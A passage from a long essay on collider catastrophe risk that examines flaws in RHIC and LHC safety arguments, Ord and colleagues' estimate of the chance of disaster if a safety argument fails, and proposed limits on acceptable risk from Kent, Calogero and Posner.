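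The conclusion probably held for RHIC itself. Its individual quarks and gluons collide with at most about 0.2 TeV, below the 1 TeV at which the new theories allowed gravity to become strong. But the broader assurance that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could come close to making a black hole went beyond the evidence physicists had in 1999. That assurance may still have been true, since the LHC has found no sign of black holes.

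### What it means that the conclusion stood

Critics of the safety arguments also made mistakes. Kent misstated the weakest RHIC bound by a factor of two in his published paper and corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried the figure. According to Giddings and Mangano, Plaga's scenario for the LHC overstated the radiated power by a factor of 10²³. Most of the main papers in this small literature contained an error or an overconfident claim. The sample is far from random, because people examined these papers unusually closely, but it does not support the idea that physicists who write about catastrophic risk make significant mistakes only once in a thousand papers.

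Yet no correction has reversed the conclusion that the colliders were safe. One explanation is that the conclusion is true and would still have enough support if one of the arguments for it failed. Jaffe and colleagues took this view of their own case, noting that a disaster at RHIC would require several separate theoretical arguments to be wrong at once.

A less comfortable explanation is that physicists were committed to the conclusion and kept looking for arguments until they found one that worked. Johnson observed that laboratories commissioned the safety studies in response to press attention and timed their publication to fit the schedules of their machines. Ord and colleagues also warned of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one hopes for, and thought it likely to affect both advocates and protesters. If a group would have replaced any failed argument with another,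 the survival of its conclusion is weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct.

The later work on the LHC fits the first explanation better. When Giddings and Mangano found that some growth times were uncomfortably short, they reported it and looked for evidence from white dwarfs. The safety conclusion could have failed this test, since astronomers might have found no old, massive white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields. That it passed justifies some extra confidence in it.

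The machines' safe operation adds very little evidence for the safety argument. If the risk of disaster had been one in a million, they would still have had a 99.9999% chance of running without one. Their record can rule out a large risk, but it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from no risk.

Several arguments can reduce the chance of being wrong much more than one can, provided they do not share a weakness. If three unrelated arguments each have a one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if all three also depend on an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is about one in a thousand. Adding more arguments that depend on the same assumption cannot bring the chance below that.

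Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case from several arguments. The arguments from decay and charge together give more protection than two independent arguments would, because whatever made the first fail would probably make the second hold. The evidence from dense stars adds to that protection, but all three arguments rely on physicists having understood how such black holes would behave.

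The history also shows why P(¬A) and P(X|¬A), the two parts of the second term, must refer to the same kind of failure. If "failure" means any significant mistake, collider arguments fail often, but most of the mistakes leave the machine as safe as before. If it means the whole safety case collapses, failure is much rarer but would be more worrying. Combining the first definition's high failure rate with the second's greater danger would exaggerate the risk. Ord and colleagues come close to doing this when they use the gap found by Tegmark and Bostrom as evidence about the LHC, because that gap left the separate evidence against black holes and strangelets intact.

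## The chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong

Mistakes in safety arguments seem to be fairly common, but they lead to disaster only if the machine is also dangerous. The strength of the critique by Ord and colleagues therefore depends mostly on P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. If that chance is one in ten, a collider is far too risky to run even when flaws in such arguments are rare, but if it is one in a billion, the flaws hardly matter.

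### How low the chance would have to be

Ord and colleagues thought this term was the hardest in their formula to estimate, so they worked backwards and asked how small it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. The overall risk is at least P(¬A) × P(X|¬A). If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, and l is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then

6,500,000,000 × P(¬A) × P(X|¬A) ≤ l

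Purely as an illustration, they set l at 1,000. The two probabilities multiplied together can then be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They had found that many scientific arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of failing, but for the sake of argument they granted the LHC's safety report one in 10,000. This gives

P(X|¬A) ≤ (1.5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

They thought nobody had much idea of the chance of disaster if the safety argument was wrong, so it would be "overly bold" to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word, but accepted that someone might supply the missing argument.

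The table shows the overall risk for a range of values, with expected deaths in brackets. It leaves out the risk that remains if the argument is sound.

| Chance that the argument fails | Disaster 1 in 10 if it fails | Disaster 1 in 1,000 if it fails | Disaster 1 in a million if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 (6.5 million) | 1 in 100,000 (65,000) | 1 in 100 million (65) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (650,000) | 1 in a million (6,500) | 1 in a billion (6.5) |
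| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (65,000) | 1 in 10 million (650) | 1 in 10 billion (0.65) |

Informed people might disagree by a factor of 100 about how often such safety arguments fail. They could easily disagree by a factor of 100,000 about the chance of disaster if one does fail, so most of the dispute is about this second estimate.

The Oxford Martin School's summary of the paper by Ord and colleagues says the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates. That is true if P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is well above the official figures, but we still wouldn't know whether the risk is large enough to matter.

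In their one-in-a-billion example, Ord and colleagues also used a lower value for P(X|¬A), 0.1%, which is below the 0.15% limit for the LHC. Both numbers were illustrations, and the 0.1% wasn't about a collider. Still, the example suggests that 0.15% is not an obviously reckless figure for an event that seems very unlikely to begin with.

### True conclusions from flawed arguments

A flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger. A reader called Randall illustrated this in a comment on Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), which quoted the abstract of Ord and colleagues' paper. Suppose Randall publishes a paper arguing that no pink unicorn will impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong. There is then a 0.01% chance that his paper contains a serious mistake, not a 0.01% chance that a unicorn will impale him. Ord and colleagues'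 formula allows for this by multiplying the chance of a mistake by P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Anyone who quotes the error rate alone will overstate the risk.

Mathematics provides some evidence of how often flawed arguments have true conclusions. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collected anecdotes and found that wrong proofs of true theorems seem much more common than proofs of false ones. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results it covered were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the errors in David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems.

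Other fields do worse. Gwern notes that when psychologists repeat a flawed study with better methods, they typically find a much smaller effect or even the opposite one. Mathematicians, too, sometimes get the result itself wrong. Gwern gives the example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. In 1903 the mathematician Cole showed that it is the product of two smaller numbers.

So far, the collider arguments have been more like Hilbert's papers. Physicists repaired the cosmic-ray argument by turning to white dwarfs, and the conclusion stayed the same. But this pattern alone is not enough to put P(X|¬A) below 0.15%. Even if nine out of ten flawed safety arguments reached the right conclusion, the chance of disaster when an argument is flawed could still be as high as 10%. The limit allows no more than one flawed argument in 650 to conceal a real disaster, and nobody has a long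 enough record to show that the rate is that low.

### Falling back on the prior

To justify a lower figure, we have to ask what we would believe without the safety argument. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains this with two examples. Suppose a statistical model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model is faulty, we go back to our estimate without it, roughly 50%. Now suppose Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery. Even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, we have no reason to think the mistake favours Bob, so his chance stays near one in a billion.

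Alexander applied this to estimates, based on cosmic rays, that put the LHC's risk at around 10⁻²⁵. Someone who is only 99% sure that an argument is sound can use it to lower an estimate by at most a factor of a hundred, for example from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. The starting estimate, or prior, is therefore crucial, and to set it we have to decide whether a collider disaster is more like the election or the lottery.

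Ord gave one reason for caution in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a 2008 post on the Practical Ethics blog. Physicists know that their theories are incomplete, because they cannot combine quantum mechanics with relativity. A physicist in the 1880s who relied on Newton would have ruled out curved space-time, modern electronics and lasers. This is a good reason to expect theories to fail, but none of his three examples was a disaster. A commenter in *when not to use probabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, thought it quite likely that current theories are wrong but much less likely that they are wrong in just the way that would destroy the Earth.

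In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described why it is hard to settle on a probability. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than one, so if people can invent more than a million unsupported claims of a certain kind, they cannot consistently give each a probability far above one in a million. Yet it is extremely hard to be right about anything a million times in a row. Yudkowsky said that a lottery with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the LHC did, but he admitted that he could not make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only once.

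Another LessWrong discussion, *horrible lhc inconsistency*, shows how a prior can depend on a faulty argument without anyone noticing. One commenter was happy to make a million such statements without expecting any errors, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions. Another replied that this overlooked the velocity gap, so the first commenter's extreme confidence came from an argument with a known flaw.

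In the same discussion, a commenter called Roko suggested that a danger that a small minority of scientists takes seriously might deserve a probability of about one in a thousand. He conceded that this could not be a general rule, since 1,001 mutually exclusive dangers would then have a total probability above one. He thought checking how often such warnings had come true would be better.

The record of past alarms about physics experiments is reassuring but short. Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* mentions fears that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, worries about an accelerator at the SLAC laboratory, and a fear that the Tevatron might create a supernova. All were unfounded. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such alarms are correct, we would need about 2,000 false alarms and no disasters. The record also can't include a disaster that ended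 the world, because nobody would have survived to record it.

People's estimates also depend on which dangers they have heard about. Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, wrote in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) that if he started talking about self-replicating meson molecules, people would automatically assign them a risk. In *It is hard not to write satire* (2008), he suggested giving more weight to scenarios that are coherent and fit a physical theory nobody has ruled out. By that test, black holes deserve a much higher prior than killer tomatoes, though still a very low one. Sandberg admitted that divine punishment was a harder case. He did not believe in it, but he found it hard to claim that vengeful gods were so much less likely than extra dimensions that only the latter needed investigating.

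Philosophers disagree about who has to argue for their estimate of this chance. David Thorstad (2025) argued in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that strong claims without much evidence should get a tiny probability by default, and that anyone who wants to assign them a substantial one must argue for it. He was writing about the long-term future, but his point is general. Ord and colleagues put the burden on whoever wants a low number. Thorstad's example of a claim that deserves almost no probability is a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom he was criticising, replied that such inventions are far less credible than the hypothesis he was discussing. Microscopic black holes are also far more credible than the carols, because published theories predicted that the LHC might make them. But the same theories predicted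 that the black holes would vanish at once, so they don't support the claim that the LHC might make dangerous ones.

### A possible argument for a low value

For black holes, we can supply at least part of the argument that Ord and colleagues asked for. Giddings and Mangano's safety argument concerns what would happen if the LHC made black holes. Even if that argument is wrong, a disaster can happen only if the LHC makes black holes, which requires extra dimensions and strong gravity at energies the machine can reach. Suppose that in 2008 the chance of the LHC making black holes was 1%, whether or not the safety argument was sound. Then P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, is at most 1%.

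To bring the chance of disaster down to 0.15%, the remaining steps must have a combined chance of at most 15%. The black holes would have to survive instead of decaying, lose their electric charge, settle inside the Earth and grow quickly enough to matter. A mistake in the safety argument does not make any of these things true, so 15% seems high.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the one-in-a-hundred chance stays the same when the argument fails. If Giddings and Mangano were wrong about dense stars because gravity behaves in some unexpected way, black holes might also be easier to make than physicists thought. The calculation also omits dangers that nobody has imagined. I would also be wary of adding more steps, because multiplying enough guesses together can make anything look impossible.

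Even with these reservations, 0.15% looks like a defensible estimate for black holes. A figure like one in a billion would require far more confidence in each guess than anyone can justify.

### When several arguments support each other

Some readers might think that no argument can help much, since every new one could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues replied that a second argument reduces the chance of failure as long as it can hold when the first one fails. For three arguments, the chance that all of them fail is

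P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁) × P(¬A₃|¬A₁, ¬A₂)

If the arguments are independent, this is simply the three separate failure rates multiplied together.

Sandberg gave an extreme example in *It is hard not to write satire*. The physicists Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath had written a paper answering a claim made in court that the liquid helium in the LHC's cooling system might explode through cold fusion. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments against the claim. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the probability that all seven fail would be 10⁻²¹. Even at one in a hundred each, it would be 10⁻¹⁴.

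Sandberg's own paper had warned about tiny numbers like these products. Laboratories' long record of using liquid helium safely is separate evidence, but the arguments about helium's quantum properties and the fusion reaction come from the same two authors and draw on related physics. If there is a one in a million chance that all seven arguments share a mistake, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a million, which is 10¹⁵ times Sandberg's lower figure. In the same post, he explained that the number of religious believers in the world hardly affects his own view because their beliefs are not independent, so a billion of them count for much less than a billion separate pieces of evidence.

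A shared assumption does less damage if only some of the arguments depend on it. Of the three arguments about black holes, the one from decay does not involve cosmic rays, but the ones from electric charge and dense stars both do. In a comment on Aaronson, in *Better safe than sorry*, a satirical blog post, John Sidles asked what evidence there was that the most energetic cosmic rays are protons. Suppose each of the three arguments has a one in a hundred chance of failing on its own, and there is also a one in a thousand chance that physicists have misunderstood cosmic rays badly enough to defeat the last two. The chance that all three fail is then

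0.01 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. With full independence it would be one in a million, and if all three arguments shared the doubtful assumption it would be about one in a thousand. Under Ord and colleagues' limit of 1,000 expected deaths, P(X|¬A) could be as high as 15% with full independence, 1.4% if two arguments share the assumption, and only about 0.015% if all three do. Giddings and Mangano had in fact allowed for cosmic rays made entirely of iron, so Sidles's particular worry did not defeat the argument from white dwarfs.

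### Pencils, dragons and tomato sauce

Rob Adams, another reader of Schneier's blog, thought the critique would forbid even dropping a pencil. He invented the "pencilet" scenario, in which a pencil that hits the ground fast enough turns all matter in the universe into pencil. He gave physicists a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong to dismiss the scenario, and the scenario a one in ten chance of being real if they were, which makes the risk one in 100,000. Adams put the expected deaths in the millions, but with six billion people his numbers give 60,000.

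The parody depends on assigning a probability of one in ten to a mechanism that someone has just made up. Nobody has any reason to assign such a high probability, and with a realistic one the expected deaths disappear. Ord and colleagues' reply, that failing to drop the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, works for the same reason.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, extended this symmetry to the LHC. He jokingly demanded that CERN start the machine as soon as possible, in case aliens arrived and enslaved humans for being too primitive to have produced a Higgs boson. In the comments he argued seriously that critics had assumed, without evidence, that the Earth was more likely to be destroyed with the LHC on than with it off. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that Aaronson could believe this about immediate destruction. Aaronson agreed that the machine raised that risk, but said he had no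 idea whether running it made civilisation more or less likely to end by 2100. His concession weakens the symmetry for dangers from the collisions themselves, though new knowledge from the LHC might still prevent some later disaster.

Physicists used similar comparisons in public. Nima Arkani-Hamed said that quantum physics gives almost anything some probability, including a minuscule chance that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up" (*New York Times*, quoted in jdrouin, 2008, *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator*).

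In *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Carroll (2008) described how he would answer worried members of the public. He would tell those who asked in good faith that the LHC does nothing the universe has not already done many times, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars would have trapped any dangerous black holes. For those who still objected that nobody can be perfectly sure, he compared the LHC to a jar of tomato sauce. No careful scientist can rule out that the jar contains a mutated pathogen that will kill everyone within two weeks, but it would be "nuts" to eat plain pasta for that reason.

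Carroll's jar comparison works as a reply to people who demand absolute certainty, but not to Ord and colleagues, who asked how small the chance was. If opening a jar really had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, it would cause 6,500 expected deaths, and we should leave it closed. We can ignore the danger because people have opened enormous numbers of jars without causing a pandemic. The LHC had no such record of its own in 2008, so the comparison depends on the first part of Carroll's answer, the evidence from natural collisions. Carroll also claimed that the evidence from stars does not require us to understand how microscopic black holes evolve. That goes too far, because physicists have to calculate whether a star would stop a black hole and how fast the black hole would then grow.

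Ord and colleagues also argued that readers who give their paper only a 10% chance of being right should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion about a hundredfold. This is a good answer to doubts about the method, but it assumes that P(X|¬A) is one in a thousand. If the right value is one in a million, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong adds one in a billion, so even a reader who fully accepts the method should only double the reported risk.

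### What the LHC's safe running shows

The LHC ran from 2009 to 2026 without a disaster, but this does not by itself show that the safety review was right. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that the LHC posed no risk and that its whole run had some particular chance of ending in disaster. The table shows how a safe run should change that person's view.

| Chance of disaster under the second hypothesis | Chance of a safe run under it | Confidence in "no risk" after a safe run |
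|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.025% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 50.000025% |

A safe run therefore cannot settle CERN's dispute with Ord and colleagues, because both sides would have expected one. Randall regretted on Schneier's blog in 2009 that a safe run would not show anyone how they should have estimated the risk. Sandberg had made much the same point about RHIC in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, calling the absence of disasters there calming but far from conclusive.

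Ord and colleagues recommended checking risk estimates against smaller, more common accidents of the same kind. Engineers can do this with floods or aircraft faults, but the feared collider disasters have no smaller versions. For example, there are no minor strangelet accidents from which to estimate how often a strangelet would grow without limit.

The record does count against predictions that a disaster was highly likely to happen quickly. In October 2011 the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) published a post claiming that the LHC would, with a sizable probability, shrink the planet to two centimetres within a few years. This has not happened in the fifteen years since. A commenter on *when not to use probabilities* joked that Otto Rössler's theory would turn the planet into a golf ball in 50 months to 50 years. Counting from the first collisions in November 2009, the 50 months ended in January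 2014, but the 50 years will not end until 2059.

Slower disasters would not have shown any effect yet. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole would take at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, and Sokolov and Pshirkov later raised the minimum to about 100,000. If the LHC had left such a black hole inside the Earth in 2010, nobody would notice it today. The evidence against that possibility still comes mainly from the survival of old white dwarfs.

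## How small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable

Ord and colleagues judged the LHC against a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they chose purely as an illustration, but a laboratory deciding whether to start a machine needs a limit it can defend. Physicists have discussed limits for colliders ranging from about one in a billion a year to one in 10²² a year. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about what to count as a loss and how much risk a benefit can justify.

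### The danger threshold

Suppose that an experiment brings a benefit B if nothing goes wrong and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, and that holding back brings neither. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pL

This is positive only when

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the danger threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which going ahead is worse than holding back. If the possible loss is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is much larger, the threshold is very close to B/L, so making the loss ten times larger reduces the threshold to about a tenth of its previous value.

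The table below measures both the benefit and the loss in lives so that they can be compared. An experiment "worth 1,000 lives" has benefits as valuable as saving 1,000 people. Six billion was roughly the world's population when RHIC started. The last row uses Kent's rough figure for how many people might live if humanity lasts as long as the Earth.

| Lives lost in a catastrophe | Threshold if the benefit is worth 10 lives | Worth 1,000 lives | Worth 1 million lives |
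|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 6 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (future generations) | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Counting future generations lowers the acceptable chance of catastrophe by a factor of more than ten million, and plausible estimates of the value of particle physics don't differ by enough to offset that.

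### When one argument is not enough

The threshold applies to the overall chance of catastrophe, allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. For an experiment whose benefits are worth 1,000 lives, the threshold is 1 in 6 million. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and if it fails, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The resulting risk is 1 in 1 million, which is six times the threshold.

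If future generations count, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁴. Even a safety argument with only a one in 10,000 chance of failing would meet that threshold only if fewer than one in ten billion such failures led to disaster. Nobody has evidence for such a figure, so by this standard no single argument of ordinary scientific quality could justify the experiment.

Finding more arguments for safety can lower the estimated risk. If four independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the probability that all four fail is 10⁻¹². If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when all four fail, the risk is 10⁻¹⁵, which is low enough. But a one in a million chance that all four share a mistake would raise the risk to about 10⁻⁹.

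We can multiply the chances that separate arguments fail, but not two estimates of the same risk. *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001) describes an eminent colleague who wanted to multiply the theoretical limits on the risk by the limit from cosmic rays. Calogero compared this to drawing from a box that holds one black ball and one white. Theory gives a 1/2 chance of drawing black, and past draws also suggest 1/2, but it would be wrong to multiply the two and conclude that the chance is 1/4.

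Delay is another option, and the loss from waiting can be small compared with the stakes. Suppose that postponing the experiment by a year reduces the value of its benefits by 3%, equivalent to 30 lives. With six billion lives at stake, the delay is worthwhile if there is more than a one in 200 million chance that another year of research would reveal a real danger and stop the machine. Kent thought that further theory, perhaps combined with a cautious experimental programme, could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC very significantly.

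A laboratory could also increase the energy in small steps, as Plaga suggested for the LHC, but this helps only if there is some warning before the danger becomes fatal. Calogero described one possible warning, a nuclear explosion that might stop before it consumed the planet if strangelets tended to split once they grew past a certain size. He called this speculation far-fetched, and a laboratory could not count on such a warning.

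If none of these options brings the risk below the threshold, decision-makers must either give up the experiment or reject the rule that produced the threshold.

### Kent's three limits

When Kent wrote about RHIC in 2000, he found almost no serious discussion of how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment should go ahead. He proposed three limits, each stricter than the last because it adds a premise.

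Kent began with the upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, based on supernova evidence, on the risk of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years. For one person this risk is trivial, about the same as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Multiplied by six billion people, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent asked how many deaths people would accept if RHIC were certain to cause exactly that number. He guessed that most answers would be below about ten, and was sure that no government would have authorised a machine certain to kill 120. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk must be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

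This step assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. Kent derived it from two standard principles of risk analysis. The first is that rational people normally do not prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. The second is hard to reject, because that would mean arguing that the last billion deaths matter less than the first billion. The first is easier to doubt. Given a choice between 120 certain deaths and a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone, some people would take the gamble because it would most likely kill nobody.

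Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and had helped derive the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent cited the remark as a warning against trusting physicists' expertise in risk. A more reasonable objection is that 2 × 10⁻⁸ is only an upper limit on the probability, so the resulting figure of 120 deaths is not a forecast. Kent agreed and claimed only that the bound was not enough by itself to reassure anyone.

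In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), Kapusta, a physicist who later joined one of the LHC experiments, compared the lower-quality bound for a slow disaster, 1 in 5 million a year, to the odds in a lottery with five million tickets. Someone eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran, because the figure limits the chance that the laws of nature allow a disaster at all.

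If the laws of physics rule out dangerous strangelets, a second decade of collisions adds no danger. But for someone who has to decide without knowing those laws, a 1 in 5 million chance that they permit the disaster still amounts to 1,200 expected deaths. Kapusta did not believe the machines were dangerous, but he left open whether such a small chance was acceptable.

#### Consistency with radiation rules

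Kent's next limit came from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. For solid nuclear waste, the board required the yearly risk of serious harm to stay below 10⁻⁵, and operators had to keep looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. The rules applied to the people most at risk, usually a group of between a few and a few hundred, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. Kent took five deaths as representative:

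10⁻⁶ × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

He argued that a policy that refuses a one in a million yearly risk of killing five people should also refuse a risk above 10⁻¹⁵ of killing everyone. American rules lead to a similar number. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when an activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. By the same conversion, the limit on the risk of killing everyone is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

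The conversion is open to question because it treats these rules as limits on total expected deaths. They could instead be limits on the risk to each individual. A catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁶ a year exposes each person on Earth to a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, so it would just satisfy an individual limit at that level. This reading makes the rule a billion times weaker than Kent's version. The rules alone do not settle which reading is right, but Kent's seems closer to the purpose of a rule written for small groups, since a regulator who accepts a risk to a few hundred neighbours of a waste site has not agreed to the same risk for the whole world.

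#### Counting future lives

The strictest limit includes people who would never be born. Kent assumed a population of 10¹⁰ for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

This is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent left out the possibility of people settling other planets, and including it would lower the limit further.

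Kent admitted that this step is controversial, because it is unclear who suffers the loss if nobody is born. He noted that the radiation rules already give future people at least as much protection as people alive now, but protecting people who will exist is different from regretting that others never will. He asked readers whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die on a planet that remained fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must care about something beyond those deaths. He thought the public had not debated the question enough for policymakers to assume either answer.

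### Objections to such strict limits

Kent called it partly fair to object that he counted the harms of research and ignored its benefits. The objection doesn't weaken his first step, because people who reject 120 certain deaths have already taken the value of the physics into account. It is a stronger objection to the stricter limits, since research might lead to a discovery that saves a very large number of future lives.

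The threshold formula shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the research has a chance r of preventing some other catastrophe that would cost as much as the one it risks. This adds rL to the benefit, and for very large L the threshold becomes

r / (1 + r) ≈ r

The threshold no longer falls below about r, however many future lives are at stake. Kent accepted that r need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he also noted that research could lead to unforeseen harm. We would have to subtract the chance of that harm from r, and nobody knows how to estimate either one. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that 10⁻²² is the right limit, but a weak reason to believe that any particular higher limit is safe.

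Other critics told Kent that his limits were Utopian and would stop many human activities besides physics. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that society could reconsider the policy if it proved impossible to follow. Some suggested that a species, like a person, should sometimes accept danger for the sake of a better life. Kent found this arguable, but saw no agreed basis for policy other than the number of lives lost. The two cases also differ, because a person can choose danger for herself, while a collider exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries.

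### The asteroid test

People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a simpler standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Astronomers estimated that an asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so Kent put the natural extinction risk at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. This standard sets the limit at about 10⁻⁹, or far lower in a stricter version.

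The main supernova bound on the risk from RHIC, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is twice the ordinary limit of 10⁻⁹ a year. The bound for a slow disaster is 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 200 times the limit.

Kent did not see why a natural risk should justify adding an artificial one of the same size, though he knew many thoughtful people who found this test reasonable. Everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered the ones it caused. Asteroids are also a poor example of an unavoidable risk, since governments could develop ways to deflect them. And if many projects use the test, a thousand that each just pass would together create a thousand times the natural risk.

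Calogero started with the natural risk from asteroids and thought an artificial risk should be smaller by a factor of ten, a hundred, a thousand or perhaps ten thousand. He said he would probably support a worthwhile project if someone could reliably guarantee that its risk was below one in a trillion a year. With six billion people, that limit is 0.006 expected deaths a year. It is a thousand times looser than Kent's limit for people now alive and 2,000 times stricter than the RHIC bound.

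Calogero intended this limit only for large, expensive projects, of which there can never be many. If each of six billion people had a right to do something with a one in a trillion yearly chance of ending the world, the total risk would be about 0.6% a year, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 115 years. He therefore worried more about technologies that a few people can use on a small scale, and gave some experiments in molecular biology and genetic engineering as examples.

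He expected others to insist on a limit of zero, which he considered impossible. According to physics, there is a nonzero chance that the Earth will explode in the next second, and that any given breath will somehow end the world. These chances are far smaller than any limit under discussion, but a limit of zero would still rule out breathing.

Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts who unanimously considered it safe, but he objected to how they had assessed the danger. He wanted a "blue team" to assess it objectively and a "red team" to try in earnest to prove that the experiment was dangerous, early enough that cancelling it would not waste a fortune. He said he would be puzzled and disturbed if less than a few percent of the experiment's cost was spent on estimating the risk. A numerical limit on risk is of little use unless someone does the work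 to find out whether a machine meets it.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, tried to express the whole decision in dollars. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, sets out the calculation for RHIC.

Posner valued the benefits of the collider at $250 million a year for ten years and its cost at $1.7 billion. After discounting future benefits by 3% a year, this left a net gain of about $400 million. To estimate the loss from a disaster, he doubled six billion deaths to allow for future generations and valued each life at $50,000, which gives $600 trillion. He then assumed a one in 10 million chance of disaster each year. The expected loss over the ten years was about $500 million, which turned the net gain into a net loss of $100 million.

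The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion. With B at $400 million and L at $600 trillion, the threshold is about 1 in 1.5 million for the whole run, and Posner's assumed risk of about 1 in a million exceeds it.

Parson's main criticism was that small, defensible changes reverse the answer:

| Change to Posner's figures | Effect |
|---|---|
| Benefits of $200 million a year | The project is not worth its cost even with no risk |
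| CERN theorists' bound of 1 in 500 million a year | The risk costs $10 million, and the project is worthwhile |
| Brookhaven's lowest bound | The risk costs only $10,000 |
| A more usual value of life | The cost of any given risk rises 40 to 100 times |

The last change is large enough to reverse the second. With a more typical value of life, a risk at the CERN theorists' bound costs between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the entire net gain.

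Posner's probability was also weak, because he chose a figure between the upper limits that the two teams of physicists had published but used it as an estimate. His result shows at most what the risk would cost if its probability were close to those limits. *Are accelerators dangerous?*, a hostile commentary on the book, points out that Posner himself admitted that the benefits, the cost of a disaster and its probability were hard to estimate.

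Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?* cites a survey that put the median at about $7 million for American workers. Posner cut his own figure a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small chances. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. The cut also makes killing a quarter of humanity count as five times worse than killing everyone. Posner used the lower value for an asteroid that kills everyone, which put the loss at $600 trillion. For a smaller and more frequent asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity, he used $2 million a life, which put the loss at $3 quadrillion.

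Hemel, writing for Harvard's student newspaper, asked the university's physicists about Posner's argument. They answered that the risk was effectively zero, and one added that weighing risks against benefits is useful only when the risk is not effectively zero. That reply assumes the case for safety cannot be wrong. A risk very close to zero can also still matter. On Posner's figures, a one in 10 million yearly chance of catastrophe has an expected cost of $60 million a year.

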